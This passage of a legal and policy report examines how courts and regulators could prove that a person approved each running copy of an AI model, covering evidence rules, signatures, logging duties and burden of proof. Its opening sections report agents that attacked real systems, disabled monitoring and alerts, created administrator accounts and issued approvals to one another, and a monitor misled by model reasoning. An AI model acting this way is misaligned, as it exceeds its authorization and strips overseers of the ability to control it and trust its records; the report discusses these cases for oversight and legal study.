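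The agents also developed their own approvals, posting messages that told each other to hold, go ahead or stop. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, they began to sign messages with private keys. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published public keys and sent 429 signed messages. A valid signature showed that the same key had signed earlier messages, but none of the keys belonged to a person. One agent apparently acted on a signed instruction without checking the signature.

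These approvals misled one of the AI systems that METR used for its analysis. The system suggested that a malicious change to Hugging Face's code might be less worrying because the agent that made it had approval "from the board", meaning from other agents. An investigator who searched these records for the word "approved" could make the same mistake.

### Anthropic's searches of its own transcripts

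After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic looked for similar incidents in its own tests. It reviewed more than 141,000 runs and announced on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*. The earliest incident was in April. Two of the organizations had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them, so an investigator could not have relied on the victims to report the attacks.

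The review had missed a fourth incident, which happened in January. Anthropic explains that it had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and that the search overlooked a set of tests with internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August, about seven months after the incident, while assembling transcripts for METR.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and the logs of sub-agents. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent. Claude reviewed those in a second scan and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

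Finding all four again is encouraging, but four cases are a small test. Anthropic also found that one type of monitor would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. The second scan caught that incident, but it too relied on an AI model reading transcripts.

Anthropic and its own model searched records that Anthropic had collected. At OpenAI, METR could test its set of transcripts against a separate body of messages. A similar test at Anthropic might start from network records held by the testing partner or by the organizations attacked. METR has agreed to investigate for an initial eight weeks. It will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information.

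The four incidents involved seven runs of tests that Anthropic regularly carries out before releasing a model. Somebody presumably authorized these runs, though Anthropic's account does not name an approver. The limits of that permission are less clear than in OpenAI's case. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, which was untrue because of a configuration error, and none of them listed the systems it was allowed to attack. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional target.

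Nobody had authorized an attack on a real company, but an investigator comparing the model's actions with its instructions would not find a written limit that the model had crossed. A written limit might also have prevented some of the damage. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 test with added clues that the attack was unauthorized, the model went ahead much less often.

In July, Anthropic wrote that the models involved had apparently believed the targets were simulated, but it later said that it should not have made such strong claims from the models' written reasoning alone. A transcript is fairly good evidence of what an agent did, but weaker evidence of why it did it.

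### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported. He alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance. No court had ruled on these claims when International Business Times UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

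In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, agent records matter mainly as evidence of monitoring and disclosure. Bonta alleges that "the true extent" of OpenAI's violations is unknown because the company has not been transparent, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The complaint contrasts the 27 loss-of-control incidents that OpenAI had made public with the more than 80 that it had reported to state investigators. These incidents were not necessarily successful attacks. The state is using OpenAI's own count to argue that the company told the public too little.

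Bonta also cites an October OpenAI report that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If so, a lack of alerts would be poor evidence that nothing had happened. In another alleged incident, on 20 September, OpenAI detected an agent's escape within minutes, but the training run continued for two hours before staff intervened.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He cited the technical and independent reports on the incident as evidence of the company's openness.

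The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves, so the total depends on how violations are counted. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted 80 incidents, or $1.75 million if it counted 700 agents. A court might count differently, but it would probably need OpenAI's records to do so. The suit would also force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). For a company of OpenAI's size, that could easily matter more than the penalties.

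The reported claims concern how OpenAI supervised agents it had chosen to run, and do not depend on whether it ran a copy that nobody had approved.

### Why these cases do not test a rule on copies

The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents began with tests that the companies had started themselves, so the companies had transcripts and knew where to look for more. This made the incidents much easier to reconstruct. Even so, METR's first two drafts were based on a minority of the relevant activity. An unapproved copy on a rented server might have left no transcripts.

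In the OpenAI case, models started software without approval, which comes closer to the problem of unapproved copies. OpenAI found this software on its own servers. During the cleanup, responders shut down six pods (units of running software) and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that the pods contained a copy of a model.

Agents also placed their own software in the package store under the name of a trusted test program. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the software. A log would have revealed the switch only if it recorded hashes as well as names.

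The closest case involved one of OpenAI's research models. By 23 July, the company had reports that everything running on that family of models had been shut down. On 29 July, it shut down another version, which had been receiving little traffic. Somebody had presumably approved that version, but OpenAI had missed it for up to six days while trying to shut down the whole family.

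## What would a court accept as proof of approval?

If California's suit against OpenAI goes to trial, both sides will probably rely on OpenAI's records, and the judge will have to decide which ones to admit as evidence. An investigator who took the company with the 43 starts to court would also need a judge to admit the company's records, whereas before then she only had to satisfy herself.

"Proof" covers four separate things in court. A record is authentic if it is what the party offering it claims it is. It is admissible if the rules of evidence let the court consider it. Its weight is how much the judge or jury thinks it proves. It binds the person it names only if the law treats the signature as that person's act. The approval for 40 copies might be authentic, admissible and convincing on its face, but the head of deployment might still show that a colleague had used her security key.

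The Federal Rules of Evidence are the best guide to how an American court would treat approvals and logs, because federal courts use them and most states have followed them at least in part. California's courts have their own evidence code.

### Showing that the records are genuine

Under Rule 901, the party offering a record needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the record is what the party claims. The head of deployment could testify that she signed the approval. If she were unavailable, an engineer could describe the approval service and show that the signature matches the key listed under her name.

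For the deployment log, the company could use Rule 901(b)(9), which allows a party to describe the process that made a record and show that the process "produces an accurate result". An engineer would testify that the control software writes an entry whenever it starts a copy, and would explain how the company knows the times and hashes are correct.

Since 2017, parties have been able to do much of this in writing. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person certifies that an electronic process produced the record and that the process is accurate. Under Rule 902(14), a qualified person certifies that copied data matches the original, normally because the two have the same hash. The party offering the record must give the other side written notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate.

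The investigator would use Rule 902(14) for the duplicate of the log that she took from East-2. Her certificate would show that the duplicate matched the file on the company's disk that day, but not that the file was accurate or that nobody had edited it the week before.

Certificates can fail if they contain too little detail. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 *Texas Law Review* study of federal opinions on this subject, describes two examples. A Mississippi court held that tracking data from a UPS truck needed further authentication because the certificates did not address the accuracy of the system. A New York court refused to rule in advance that a whole category of spreadsheets of encrypted messages was admissible, because the government's certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability of" the information. A company that certified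 only "this is our deployment log" could expect the same objection.

The study found just 19 opinions between January 2020 and April 2026 that discussed authentication under Rule 901(b)(9), and in only two had the party offering the evidence relied on that rule. Thirteen mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge as another route. Calling an engineer who knows the logging software is therefore probably the safer choice. (Nineteen written opinions say little about the many cases in which nobody objects.)

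The legal scholar Edward Imwinkelried wants to repeal Rule 901(b)(9) because it confuses whether a record is genuine with whether it is accurate. A genuine log can still be wrong, as when a machine's slow clock records a 09:01 start as 08:58. The committee that drafts changes to the rules accepts the criticism but has left the rule unchanged for now.

The committee has also drafted a stricter test for evidence that generative AI may have fabricated, but has not proposed adopting it. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee, describes the test in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). A party that calls an item fabricated would first have to produce enough evidence to support that finding. The other party would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic, which is harder than meeting the usual test.

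The draft covers fabricated text as well as video, so it would seem to cover log entries that an AI agent had falsified. METR's finding that at least 96 OpenAI transcripts listed a command that had not run could justify an inquiry into those transcripts, but a bare claim that "an AI could have written this" would not.

### Why machine entries are usually not hearsay

A court may still exclude a genuine record as hearsay, an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove the statement is true. Courts distrust hearsay because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made the statement.

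The federal definition of hearsay covers only statements made by a person. In 2015, in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado*, a federal appeals court held that a marker on a Google Earth image, showing where border agents had arrested a man, was not hearsay because the program had placed and labeled it automatically. If an agent had placed the marker by hand and typed the label, it would have been the agent's statement. Furman reasons from the rule's purpose that AI output is not hearsay either, because cross-examination is the remedy for hearsay and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

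An automatic entry such as "14:05, start, copy 41, weights e03f" is normally not hearsay, whoever offers it. The party offering it still has to show that it is genuine, and the other side can argue that the clock was wrong.

A deployment log may also contain words that people typed. If an engineer restarts a copy by hand and enters "old machine confirmed off" as the reason, the entry is his statement, and a company that offers it to prove that the old machine was off needs an exception to the hearsay rule. An investigator should therefore find out which fields the software filled in and which a person did, since the two look alike in many logs.

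The approval itself mostly falls outside the hearsay rule for another reason. When the head of deployment signs "I approve up to 40 copies", she is giving permission, not describing something that has happened. Lawyers call such words a verbal act. A court can consider them to establish that she gave permission, just as it can consider the words of a contract. But if the record also states that she signed at 16:03, that is an assertion of fact, and the company would do better to prove the time with a receipt from an outside service.

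The hearsay rule is hard to apply to text written by AI agents. Suppose an agent writes in its task summary, "Anna approved three more copies by phone." On a literal reading of the rule, this isn't hearsay, because no person wrote it. But if the agent was repeating what an engineer had told it, the summary contains a person's statement, and a judge should treat that part as hearsay. If the agent invented the call, the hearsay rule wouldn't address the problem, and the other side would have to challenge the summary as unreliable.

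### The same log for and against the developer

Under Rule 801(d)(2), a party's statement is not hearsay when its opponent offers it, but a party can't use this rule to offer its own statements. For a company, the rule includes statements its employees made during their employment about matters within their jobs. The opponent doesn't have to show that the statement was reliable, or even that the employee had firsthand knowledge.

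A company can't use this rule to introduce its own statements, so it will usually turn to Rule 803(6), the exception for business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at about the time of the event. The company must have kept the record in the course of its regular activity and made such records as a regular practice. A witness or a certificate has to establish all of this. The judge will still exclude the record if the opponent shows that its source or the way it was made is untrustworthy.

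| Evidence | A regulator offers it against the developer | The developer offers it for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic start entries | Not hearsay; the developer can hardly deny that its own log is genuine | Not hearsay; the developer must explain or certify its system |
| Engineer's typed note that an old machine was off | Statement by the opposing party | Business record, if it meets every condition |
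| Engineer's later email that the approver agreed by phone | Statement by the opposing party | Normally hearsay; the engineer or the approver has to testify |

The conditions matter most for records a company writes after trouble starts. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court excluded a railroad's record of its train driver's account of an accident because the railroad made such records mainly for lawsuits, not for running trains. The same objection would apply to a memo from 20 May listing the approvals for the 43 starts, but not to the entries the software made on 6 May.

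For automatic entries, then, the two sides differ less in whether they can get the log admitted than in how much weight it carries. A judge or jury has good reason to believe a log that records its owner's violation, since few companies would invent one. The same log is weaker evidence that the company did nothing wrong, because the company wrote it, could usually edit it, and benefits if people believe it. Hash chains with outside checkpoints are far more than a court requires to admit the log, but the company can use them to answer the accusation that it changed the log.

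Under Rule 803(7), a party can also use the absence of an entry to prove that an event did not happen, if the business regularly recorded such events and nothing suggests that the records are untrustworthy. A regulator could use the grant log to show that nobody had issued a grant for the copy that started at 22:10 on 7 May. The company could use the deployment log to show that there was no forty-fourth start on East-2.

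A judge might well admit the company's evidence even though, as Zhao proved, a log written by the audited party can't establish that nothing is missing from it. Evidence only has to make a fact somewhat more likely, and courts routinely decide cases on records that fall short of an auditor's standard. But a company that wins on this basis has shown only that the court considered it more likely than not, on the evidence it heard, that every copy was approved.

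### Proposed Rule 707 and opinions from machines

Some evidence about AI copies would resemble an expert's opinion more than a log entry. For example, a fingerprinting program might compare a file from a rented server with the customer support model and report a similarity of 0.97. If a person gave this opinion in court, Rule 702 would require her to be a qualified expert who had applied reliable methods to sufficient facts. A party might try to avoid those requirements by submitting the program's output without an expert.

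Proposed Rule 707 would close that gap by applying the same standards to the output itself. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the rules committee began considering the subject in October 2023 and voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Department of Justice opposed. The public could comment from August 2025 until February 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments.

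The published draft covered all "machine-generated evidence" except the output of "simple scientific instruments", and many commenters thought this was too broad. The trial lawyers' association AAJ (2026) objected that there is "a vast difference" between a Google Maps search result and the reading on a mercury thermometer, one of the committee's examples of a simple instrument. National Law Review reported that the AAJ also feared judges would apply the rule to location data and surveillance footage. A company could have raised a similar concern about deployment logs.

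On 7 May 2026, the committee revised the draft to cover only the products of artificial intelligence. A party would ordinarily have to call an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The committee decided to consult technical experts before publishing this version. Its decision went to the Standing Committee, the body above it, which met in early June. National Law Review says the Standing Committee sent the rule back, but Furman makes clear that his committee had already held it back in May.

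At the consultation in Boston on 15 October, panelists struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). They also discussed the deepfake draft, on which the committee appears split, perhaps because only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had reported a deepfake challenge. By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026). Even if the committee revives Rule 707, it must publish the new version for comment, and the *Texas Law Review* study put the earliest possible effective date at December 2029.

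The rule would probably not apply to a plain deployment log, because both drafts cover only evidence that would be expert testimony under Rule 702 if a witness gave it. A technician who saw copy 41 start at 14:05 and wrote it down could testify to that as an ordinary witness. Noticing that a program has started and reading a clock don't require expert analysis. An automatic log entry records the same kind of fact.

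The revised draft's definition of artificial intelligence could cause some confusion here because it includes any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives people have set. The software that decides when East-2 needs another copy might well qualify. But the log entry records only that the software started a copy, not whether it should have.

METR's count of about 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack, which depended on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgment of each transcript, is a better example of what the committee had in mind. Rule 702 would apply directly if METR's researchers defended that method on the witness stand, and Rule 707 would apply if a party submitted the model's answers without such testimony. Under the draft guidance, the judge would ask whether anybody had validated the process in similar circumstances, what records the system keeps or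 deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce the result. The model's mistakes, which METR admits, would then matter a good deal.

### Electronic signatures and timestamps in the European Union

The EU has gone further than the United States in defining in advance the legal effect of particular kinds of signature. Its 2014 eIDAS regulation, which applies in every member state, distinguishes three levels of electronic signature and gives special status to certain timestamps.

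| Type | Requirements | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Simple signature | Electronic data that a person uses to sign, such as a typed name | A court may not reject it merely because it is electronic |
| Advanced signature | Identifies the signer and is linked only to her; she can keep the key under her sole control; any later change to the document is detectable | The same rule, though a court will usually give it more weight |
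| Qualified signature | An advanced signature made with a certified device and backed by a certificate from an approved provider, which must verify her identity | The same effect as a handwritten signature, in all member states |
| Qualified timestamp | An approved provider links the data to an accurate time source and signs or seals the result | A court presumes that the time is correct and the data unchanged |

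The head of deployment's signature, made with a key on her own device, would probably count as an advanced signature if the company's directory reliably identified her. It would not be qualified, because no approved provider had checked who she was. Schrock's draft leaves that check to the company. An AI company in Europe could instead have its approvers use qualified signatures, which are already available commercially.

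Some approved providers keep the signer's key on their own servers and use it when she confirms on her phone. This resembles the arrangement Schrock advises against, in which a company's server signs for its employees. The important difference is that the provider is independent of the AI company and has to pass regular audits. Using such a provider doesn't solve the problem of the misleading screen.

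Giving a qualified electronic signature the same legal status as a handwritten one does not settle who signed, because handwritten signatures can be forged. How much a qualified signature proves depends on national law. Germany's code of civil procedure, for example, treats a declaration with a valid qualified signature as apparently genuine. The alleged signer can overturn this only with facts that raise serious doubt that she made the declaration. Simply denying it would not be enough, but evidence that a colleague had her card and PIN might be.

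The timestamp may be more useful for a rule on AI copies. If the company obtained a qualified timestamp on the signed approval at 16:05 on 5 May, a court would presume that the approval existed by then in exactly that form. Anyone who claimed the company had backdated the approval would have to prove it.

A 2024 amendment extended this approach to electronic ledgers, including logs whose entries can't be changed unnoticed. If an approved provider keeps the ledger and it meets the requirements, a court presumes that the entries are intact and in the right order. A company that kept its deployment log this way would have a strong answer to anyone who claimed that it had edited the 43 entries. The presumption doesn't cover completeness, so it wouldn't help against a claim that a 44th copy had run without an entry.

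### The English presumption that computers work

Courts in England and Wales are more trusting. Unless someone produces evidence to the contrary, they presume that a computer was working properly at the relevant time, so the party relying on its output doesn't have to prove that the system was reliable.

The law used to be stricter in criminal cases. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, the party offering a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, found this requirement impractical, and Parliament repealed it in 1999. The older common-law presumption about mechanical instruments took its place.

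The presumption puts the burden of finding a fault on the person least able to find it, as the Post Office cases showed. The Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, built by Fujitsu, to calculate how much money each branch should hold. When a branch had less, the Post Office often accused the sub-postmaster who ran it of theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015 in cases based on Horizon data. In many cases no money was missing, so the accused could not explain the shortfall, and most had no access to the system's error records.

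In 2019, in a civil case led by the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates, the High Court found that errors in Horizon could and did create false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, largely because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems. Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024.

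An operator's deployment log resembles Horizon in several ways. The operator controls it, the operator's engineers may be able to change entries, and an accused employee would have trouble proving an entry false. Suppose the company blamed an engineer for the two starts without grants because the log listed his account. Under the presumption, he would have to produce some evidence of a malfunction before the company had to prove that the log was reliable. He would need the log's error reports, its access records and the names of everyone who could edit it, all of which the company holds. A court that had learned from Horizon would make the company disclose this information early.

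The presumption also does not directly help with missing entries, because logging software that never receives an event is still working as designed.

From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice sought views on changing the presumption in criminal cases. It suggested focusing on evidence that software generates and excluding material that a device merely stores, such as text messages and photographs. The distinction is hard to draw, as the American committee also discovered. Anyone preparing an English case should check whether Parliament or the courts have since changed the rule.

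One sensible reform would require the party offering the log to disclose known faults, recent changes and who has editing rights, but not to prove that every computer had worked perfectly. That would avoid most of the trouble with section 69, because a company can disclose these facts far more easily than it can prove that its software has no errors.

### "Non-repudiation" and the right to dispute a signature

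A digital signature proves mathematically that somebody used the signer's private key, but not who. The head of deployment can therefore still argue in court that a colleague or malicious software used her key, even though security engineers often claim that signatures provide non-repudiation, meaning that the signer can't credibly deny having signed.

An American court would decide from the evidence whether a person had approved an AI copy. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents courts from rejecting a signature merely because it is electronic. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which 49 states have adopted, attributes an electronic signature to a person "if it was the act of the person". A party may prove this in any manner, including by showing how well the security procedure worked. UETA does not presume that the owner of a key made every signature with it.

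Two California decisions on employment agreements illustrate this. In *Ruiz v. Moss Bros. Auto Group* (2014), an employer produced an agreement with an employee's name, the words "Electronic Signature", and a date and time. The employee did not remember signing it. A manager declared that he had, but did not explain how she knew, and the appeals court held that this was not enough. In *Espejo v. Southern California Permanente Medical Group* (2016), the court found it sufficient that the employer described the private username and password the employee had received, the password he then had to choose, and the steps he had to complete before his name appeared.

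In such a dispute, an AI company would have strong evidence that the signature was the approver's if it had kept the attestation from her device, the record of who had checked her identity, and the approval service's activity log. A company that kept only the signed file could be in the manager's position, even with far better cryptography.

UETA and E-SIGN may not apply to an approval inside a company, because both concern transactions between two or more persons. A court might treat the approval as a transaction between the head of deployment and her employer, or as the company's internal act. It would probably look at the same evidence either way. Still, a rule on AI copies could avoid this question by stating how a party proves that the approver signed.

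Both laws also recognize agreements made by "electronic agents", programs that act without a person reviewing each step. This keeps an online shop from escaping a contract because its software accepted the order, but it would undermine a rule that requires human approval. If an AI agent on the approver's laptop clicked "approve", a company could argue that the click legally counts as the approver's own. The rule should state that only an act by the approver personally counts.

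Even if the head of deployment signed, she may say that what she signed was different from what she saw. American contract law generally holds people to documents they could have read but didn't, so a careless approver would have a weak case. But it makes an exception when deception hides the basic nature of the document and the signer had no reasonable opportunity to discover it. The Bybit signers would have a strong argument for this exception, because their web page showed a routine transfer while they signed away control of the wallet. For an AI approval, a court would also have to decide whether a rule requiring "explicit" approval requires the approver to understand more than someone signing a contract must.

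### The 43 starts before a federal judge

Suppose a federal agency sues the company under a rule that requires an approved grant for every start, citing the two copies that started without grants on the evening of 7 May. Because the case is civil, the agency has to show that its claims are more likely true than not.

The agency offers the cloud provider's list of machine starts, with a certificate from a provider employee who knows how the billing system works. The entries are automatic, so hearsay is not a problem. The agency then offers the company's deployment log, which shows what the two machines loaded, and the grant log, which has no entry for either start. The company handed over both logs itself, so it can't easily claim they aren't genuine.

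An engineer's email from 8 May reads, "I started two by hand last night to clear the queue. Anna said it was fine." Anna is the head of deployment. The agency can use the first sentence against the company because the engineer was writing about his job while he worked there. If the company offers the second sentence to show that Anna agreed, it is hearsay, and she or the engineer would have to testify about the conversation. The company might argue that fairness requires the judge to admit the whole email once the agency has used part of it. The rules allow this when the missing part is needed to prevent a misleading impression, and a judge could reasonably accept the argument here, but Anna's spoken "fine" still would not be a grant.

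The company also offers the signed approval for 40 copies, an engineer's explanation of the approval service, and an outside log's receipt dated 16:05 on 5 May. It repeats that no more than 40 copies ever ran at once. The judge admits all of this, and the jury may well believe it. This evidence doesn't excuse the two missing grants, but it might persuade the court to impose a smaller penalty.

The investigator could testify about how she matched the 43 starts to the grants, and the agency could present her table as a summary of records too long to read in court. In a criminal prosecution of the engineer, the agency's lawyers could not simply send a colleague to repeat her report. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court limited that practice because a defendant has the right to confront the analyst whose statements the prosecution uses.

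Now suppose the head of deployment disputes the signature. She has since left the company, and she testifies that she was on a plane on the afternoon of 5 May and had left her security key and PIN with a colleague. The signature still verifies, and the outside receipt still shows that the approval existed by 16:05, but both facts are consistent with her account. The company would need building records, messages or the colleague's testimony to show that she had signed.

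If the jury believed her, the company would lose much more than the argument about two starts, because every grant on East-2 depended on the colleague's signature, and the colleague had no authority to approve anything. The agency could then ask to amend its complaint to cover all 43 starts, including the 40 that had matched the approval in every other respect.

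## Who must keep the records, and who loses when they are missing?

The agency in that lawsuit relied on the two evening starts. It left out the copy that started at 03:20 on 7 May because the company had lost its grant log for that hour. Whether the agency could also win on the 03:20 start depends on who had to keep the log and which side its absence counts against. The EU AI Act and the frontier-AI laws of California and New York all require some records, but none requires an approval record for each copy.

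### Logs under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are systems for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing (Annex III), and systems that affect the safety of certain regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I). A model that answers customers' questions is normally neither, so these duties would not have covered the 40 copies on East-2.

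*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that a high-risk system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its life. It limits this to events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, or monitor the system in use. A provider might well log the start of each copy for these purposes, but the article doesn't mention starts or approvals. Zhao objects that it doesn't specify which records would settle a claim or who should write them.

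The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, and who verified the result. Article 14 normally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU legislators have therefore already written a rule requiring logs to identify the people who confirmed a machine's output, though only for this use.

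For other high-risk systems, Article 14 requires that the system be designed so people can understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers, the organizations that use a system, to assign this oversight to competent people. A company could satisfy both articles even if no one had approved a particular copy.

Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Article 19 on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission's *Article 26* summary gives the same minimum for deployers. If a customer runs the system on its own machines, the customer alone may control the logs, and then only the customer has to keep them.

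None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also explains how the Act treats older systems. If a provider lawfully put one unit of a system into service before the relevant date, it can supply more units of the same type and model afterwards without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. The exemption thus depends on when the first unit appeared, and a company could presumably add thousands of copies of an old system without having to log any of them. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

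The same regulation gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can order a company to keep any data and documents that the office considers necessary for checking compliance. The office has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, but a company may be free to delete its logs after six months, so an order to keep them could come too late.

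Losing the logs of a high-risk system can itself lead to a fine. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* caps fines for most breaches by operators at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models comes closer to a register of copies. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to keep an internal register of the devices and locations where they store unreleased weights. The register covers stored copies and doesn't have to name anyone who approved a running copy.

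### Frontier-AI laws in the American states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. If a developer blacks out part of a published document, it must keep the full version for five years.

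An unapproved copy is not automatically a critical safety incident, but it might become one if the developer lost control of the model and somebody was hurt, or if the model deceived its developer to escape monitoring in a way that clearly increased catastrophic risk. The developer would then have to report the incident, but the law would not require it to produce an approval for each of its other copies.

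A developer could, however, require such approvals of itself. SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. If the framework said that a named person approves every copy and that the company keeps the records for five years, California could enforce that promise, so developers have some reason not to make it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, largely follows California's model. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties for repeated violations can reach $3 million. Like California's law, it covers plans, disclosures and incidents but does not require a register of copies. A developer operating in Illinois also needs to check that state's frontier-AI law.

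### Two existing rules for human approvals

Other areas of law already specify in detail how a person must approve something electronically. American doctors who electronically prescribe controlled drugs, such as opioids, must follow Part 1311 of the Drug Enforcement Administration's (DEA) regulations. Drug manufacturers and other companies that keep electronic records for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must follow Part 11 of its regulations.

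| | Controlled-drug prescriptions (Part 1311) | FDA electronic records (Part 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An approved outside body checks the prescriber's identity; hospitals may check their own staff | The organization checks the person's identity before issuing a signature |
| Signing | Two of these: a password or similar secret, a biometric such as a fingerprint, a separate physical device | Two components, such as a user name and password, or a biometric |
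| Audit trail | Creation, changes, signing, sending and deletion; software reviews the trail daily for security incidents | Automatic, with times; a change may not hide the earlier entry |
| Retention | At least two years | As long as the underlying record, for which another rule sets the period |

The prescription rules also separate preparing an approval from giving it. A nurse or other assistant may enter the details, but only the prescriber may sign. Before she signs, the screen must show the patient, the drug, its strength and the quantity, along with a notice that completing the two-factor check is a legal signature. She can sign several prescriptions together if they are for the same patient. A rule on AI copies could likewise let capacity-planning software prepare a request for 40 copies but require the head of deployment to sign it.

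In a doctor's practice, two people must act together to give somebody permission to sign, and one of them must be a registered prescriber. A similar rule at an AI company would make it harder for an administrator to list a false approver. An outside auditor or certification body must also examine the software before anyone uses it for these prescriptions, and at least every two years after that. The pharmacy keeps its own record of what it received, so an investigator can compare two sets of records.

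A prescriber may not share her signing device or password. If she loses the device, she must report it within one business day of noticing. If she doesn't, the DEA may hold her responsible for any prescriptions someone signs with it. Under a similar rule, the head of deployment who left her security key and PIN with a colleague could not escape responsibility just by proving she was on a plane. But she still would not have approved the 40 copies, so the rule should state whether the copies count as approved or whether she is only liable for her carelessness.

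Part 11 is looser about the signing itself, since a user name is hardly secret and the two components may amount to one password. But two of its rules would be useful for AI copies. Each signed record must state what the signature means, such as that the signer reviewed, approved or wrote the document. An investigator could then tell whether the head of deployment had approved the 40 copies or only seen the request. Companies must also ensure that using someone else's signature would take at least two people working together.

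After companies complained about the cost, the FDA announced in 2003 that it would not normally enforce some of Part 11's own requirements, including those on audit trails. It continued to enforce the underlying duties to keep records. Legislators who want detailed rules for AI approvals should expect the same complaints, and would be wise to apply the rules to batches of copies from the start.

Part 1311 is the better of the two models, mainly because of its outside checks. It still would not have prevented the Bybit theft, because the prescriber relies on the screen of the same software that prepares her signature.

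### Three ways to write a copying rule

A legislature that has decided what an approval must look like still has to decide what happens if nobody can find one. It can write that part of the rule in at least three ways.

**The authority must prove that there was no approval.** This is the usual arrangement, because whoever alleges a violation normally has to prove it. For the 03:20 start, the authority can show that a copy ran and that no surviving record contains a grant. But 40 of the 42 other starts had grants, and an engineer started the other two manually. If the control software started the 03:20 copy in the ordinary way, it probably had a grant too. The authority would fail to prove its case, even though the company lost the log.

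**The developer proves that there was an approval.** Licensing laws often work like this. In *R v Edwards* (1974), the English Court of Appeal upheld a man's conviction for selling alcohol without a license, although the prosecution had offered no evidence that he lacked one. A person with a license can easily produce it, and the court saw no reason to make the prosecution search for a document that might not exist. Similarly, under the EU's data protection regulation, a company that relies on a person's consent to use her data must be able to show that she gave it.

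Moving the burden of proof may change less than it seems. The company could answer with the same statistics, and a judge might find it more likely than not that the 03:20 start had a grant. To make the missing record decisive, the rule would have to limit what counts as proof, for example by accepting only the grant itself, a token with the server's signature, or a receipt from an outside service. The company would then lose on the 03:20 start unless it had archived the token.

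**Failing to keep the record is itself an offence.** The authority only has to prove that the company had a duty to keep the grant log and no longer has it. It doesn't have to prove anything about the approval. Similarly, under American drug law, pharmacies, distributors and others who handle controlled drugs can face a civil penalty if they negligently fail to keep a required record, even when no drugs are missing. This fits Zhao's advice to report a lost log separately from the verdict on the start itself.

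| Rule | What would save the company | Likely result for the 03:20 start |
|---|---|---|
| Authority proves there was no approval | Continued doubt | No violation |
| Developer proves approval with any evidence | Evidence that a grant probably existed | Uncertain, but the company has a good case |
| Developer proves approval with specified records | The grant, a signed token or an outside receipt | Violation, unless it has one of these |
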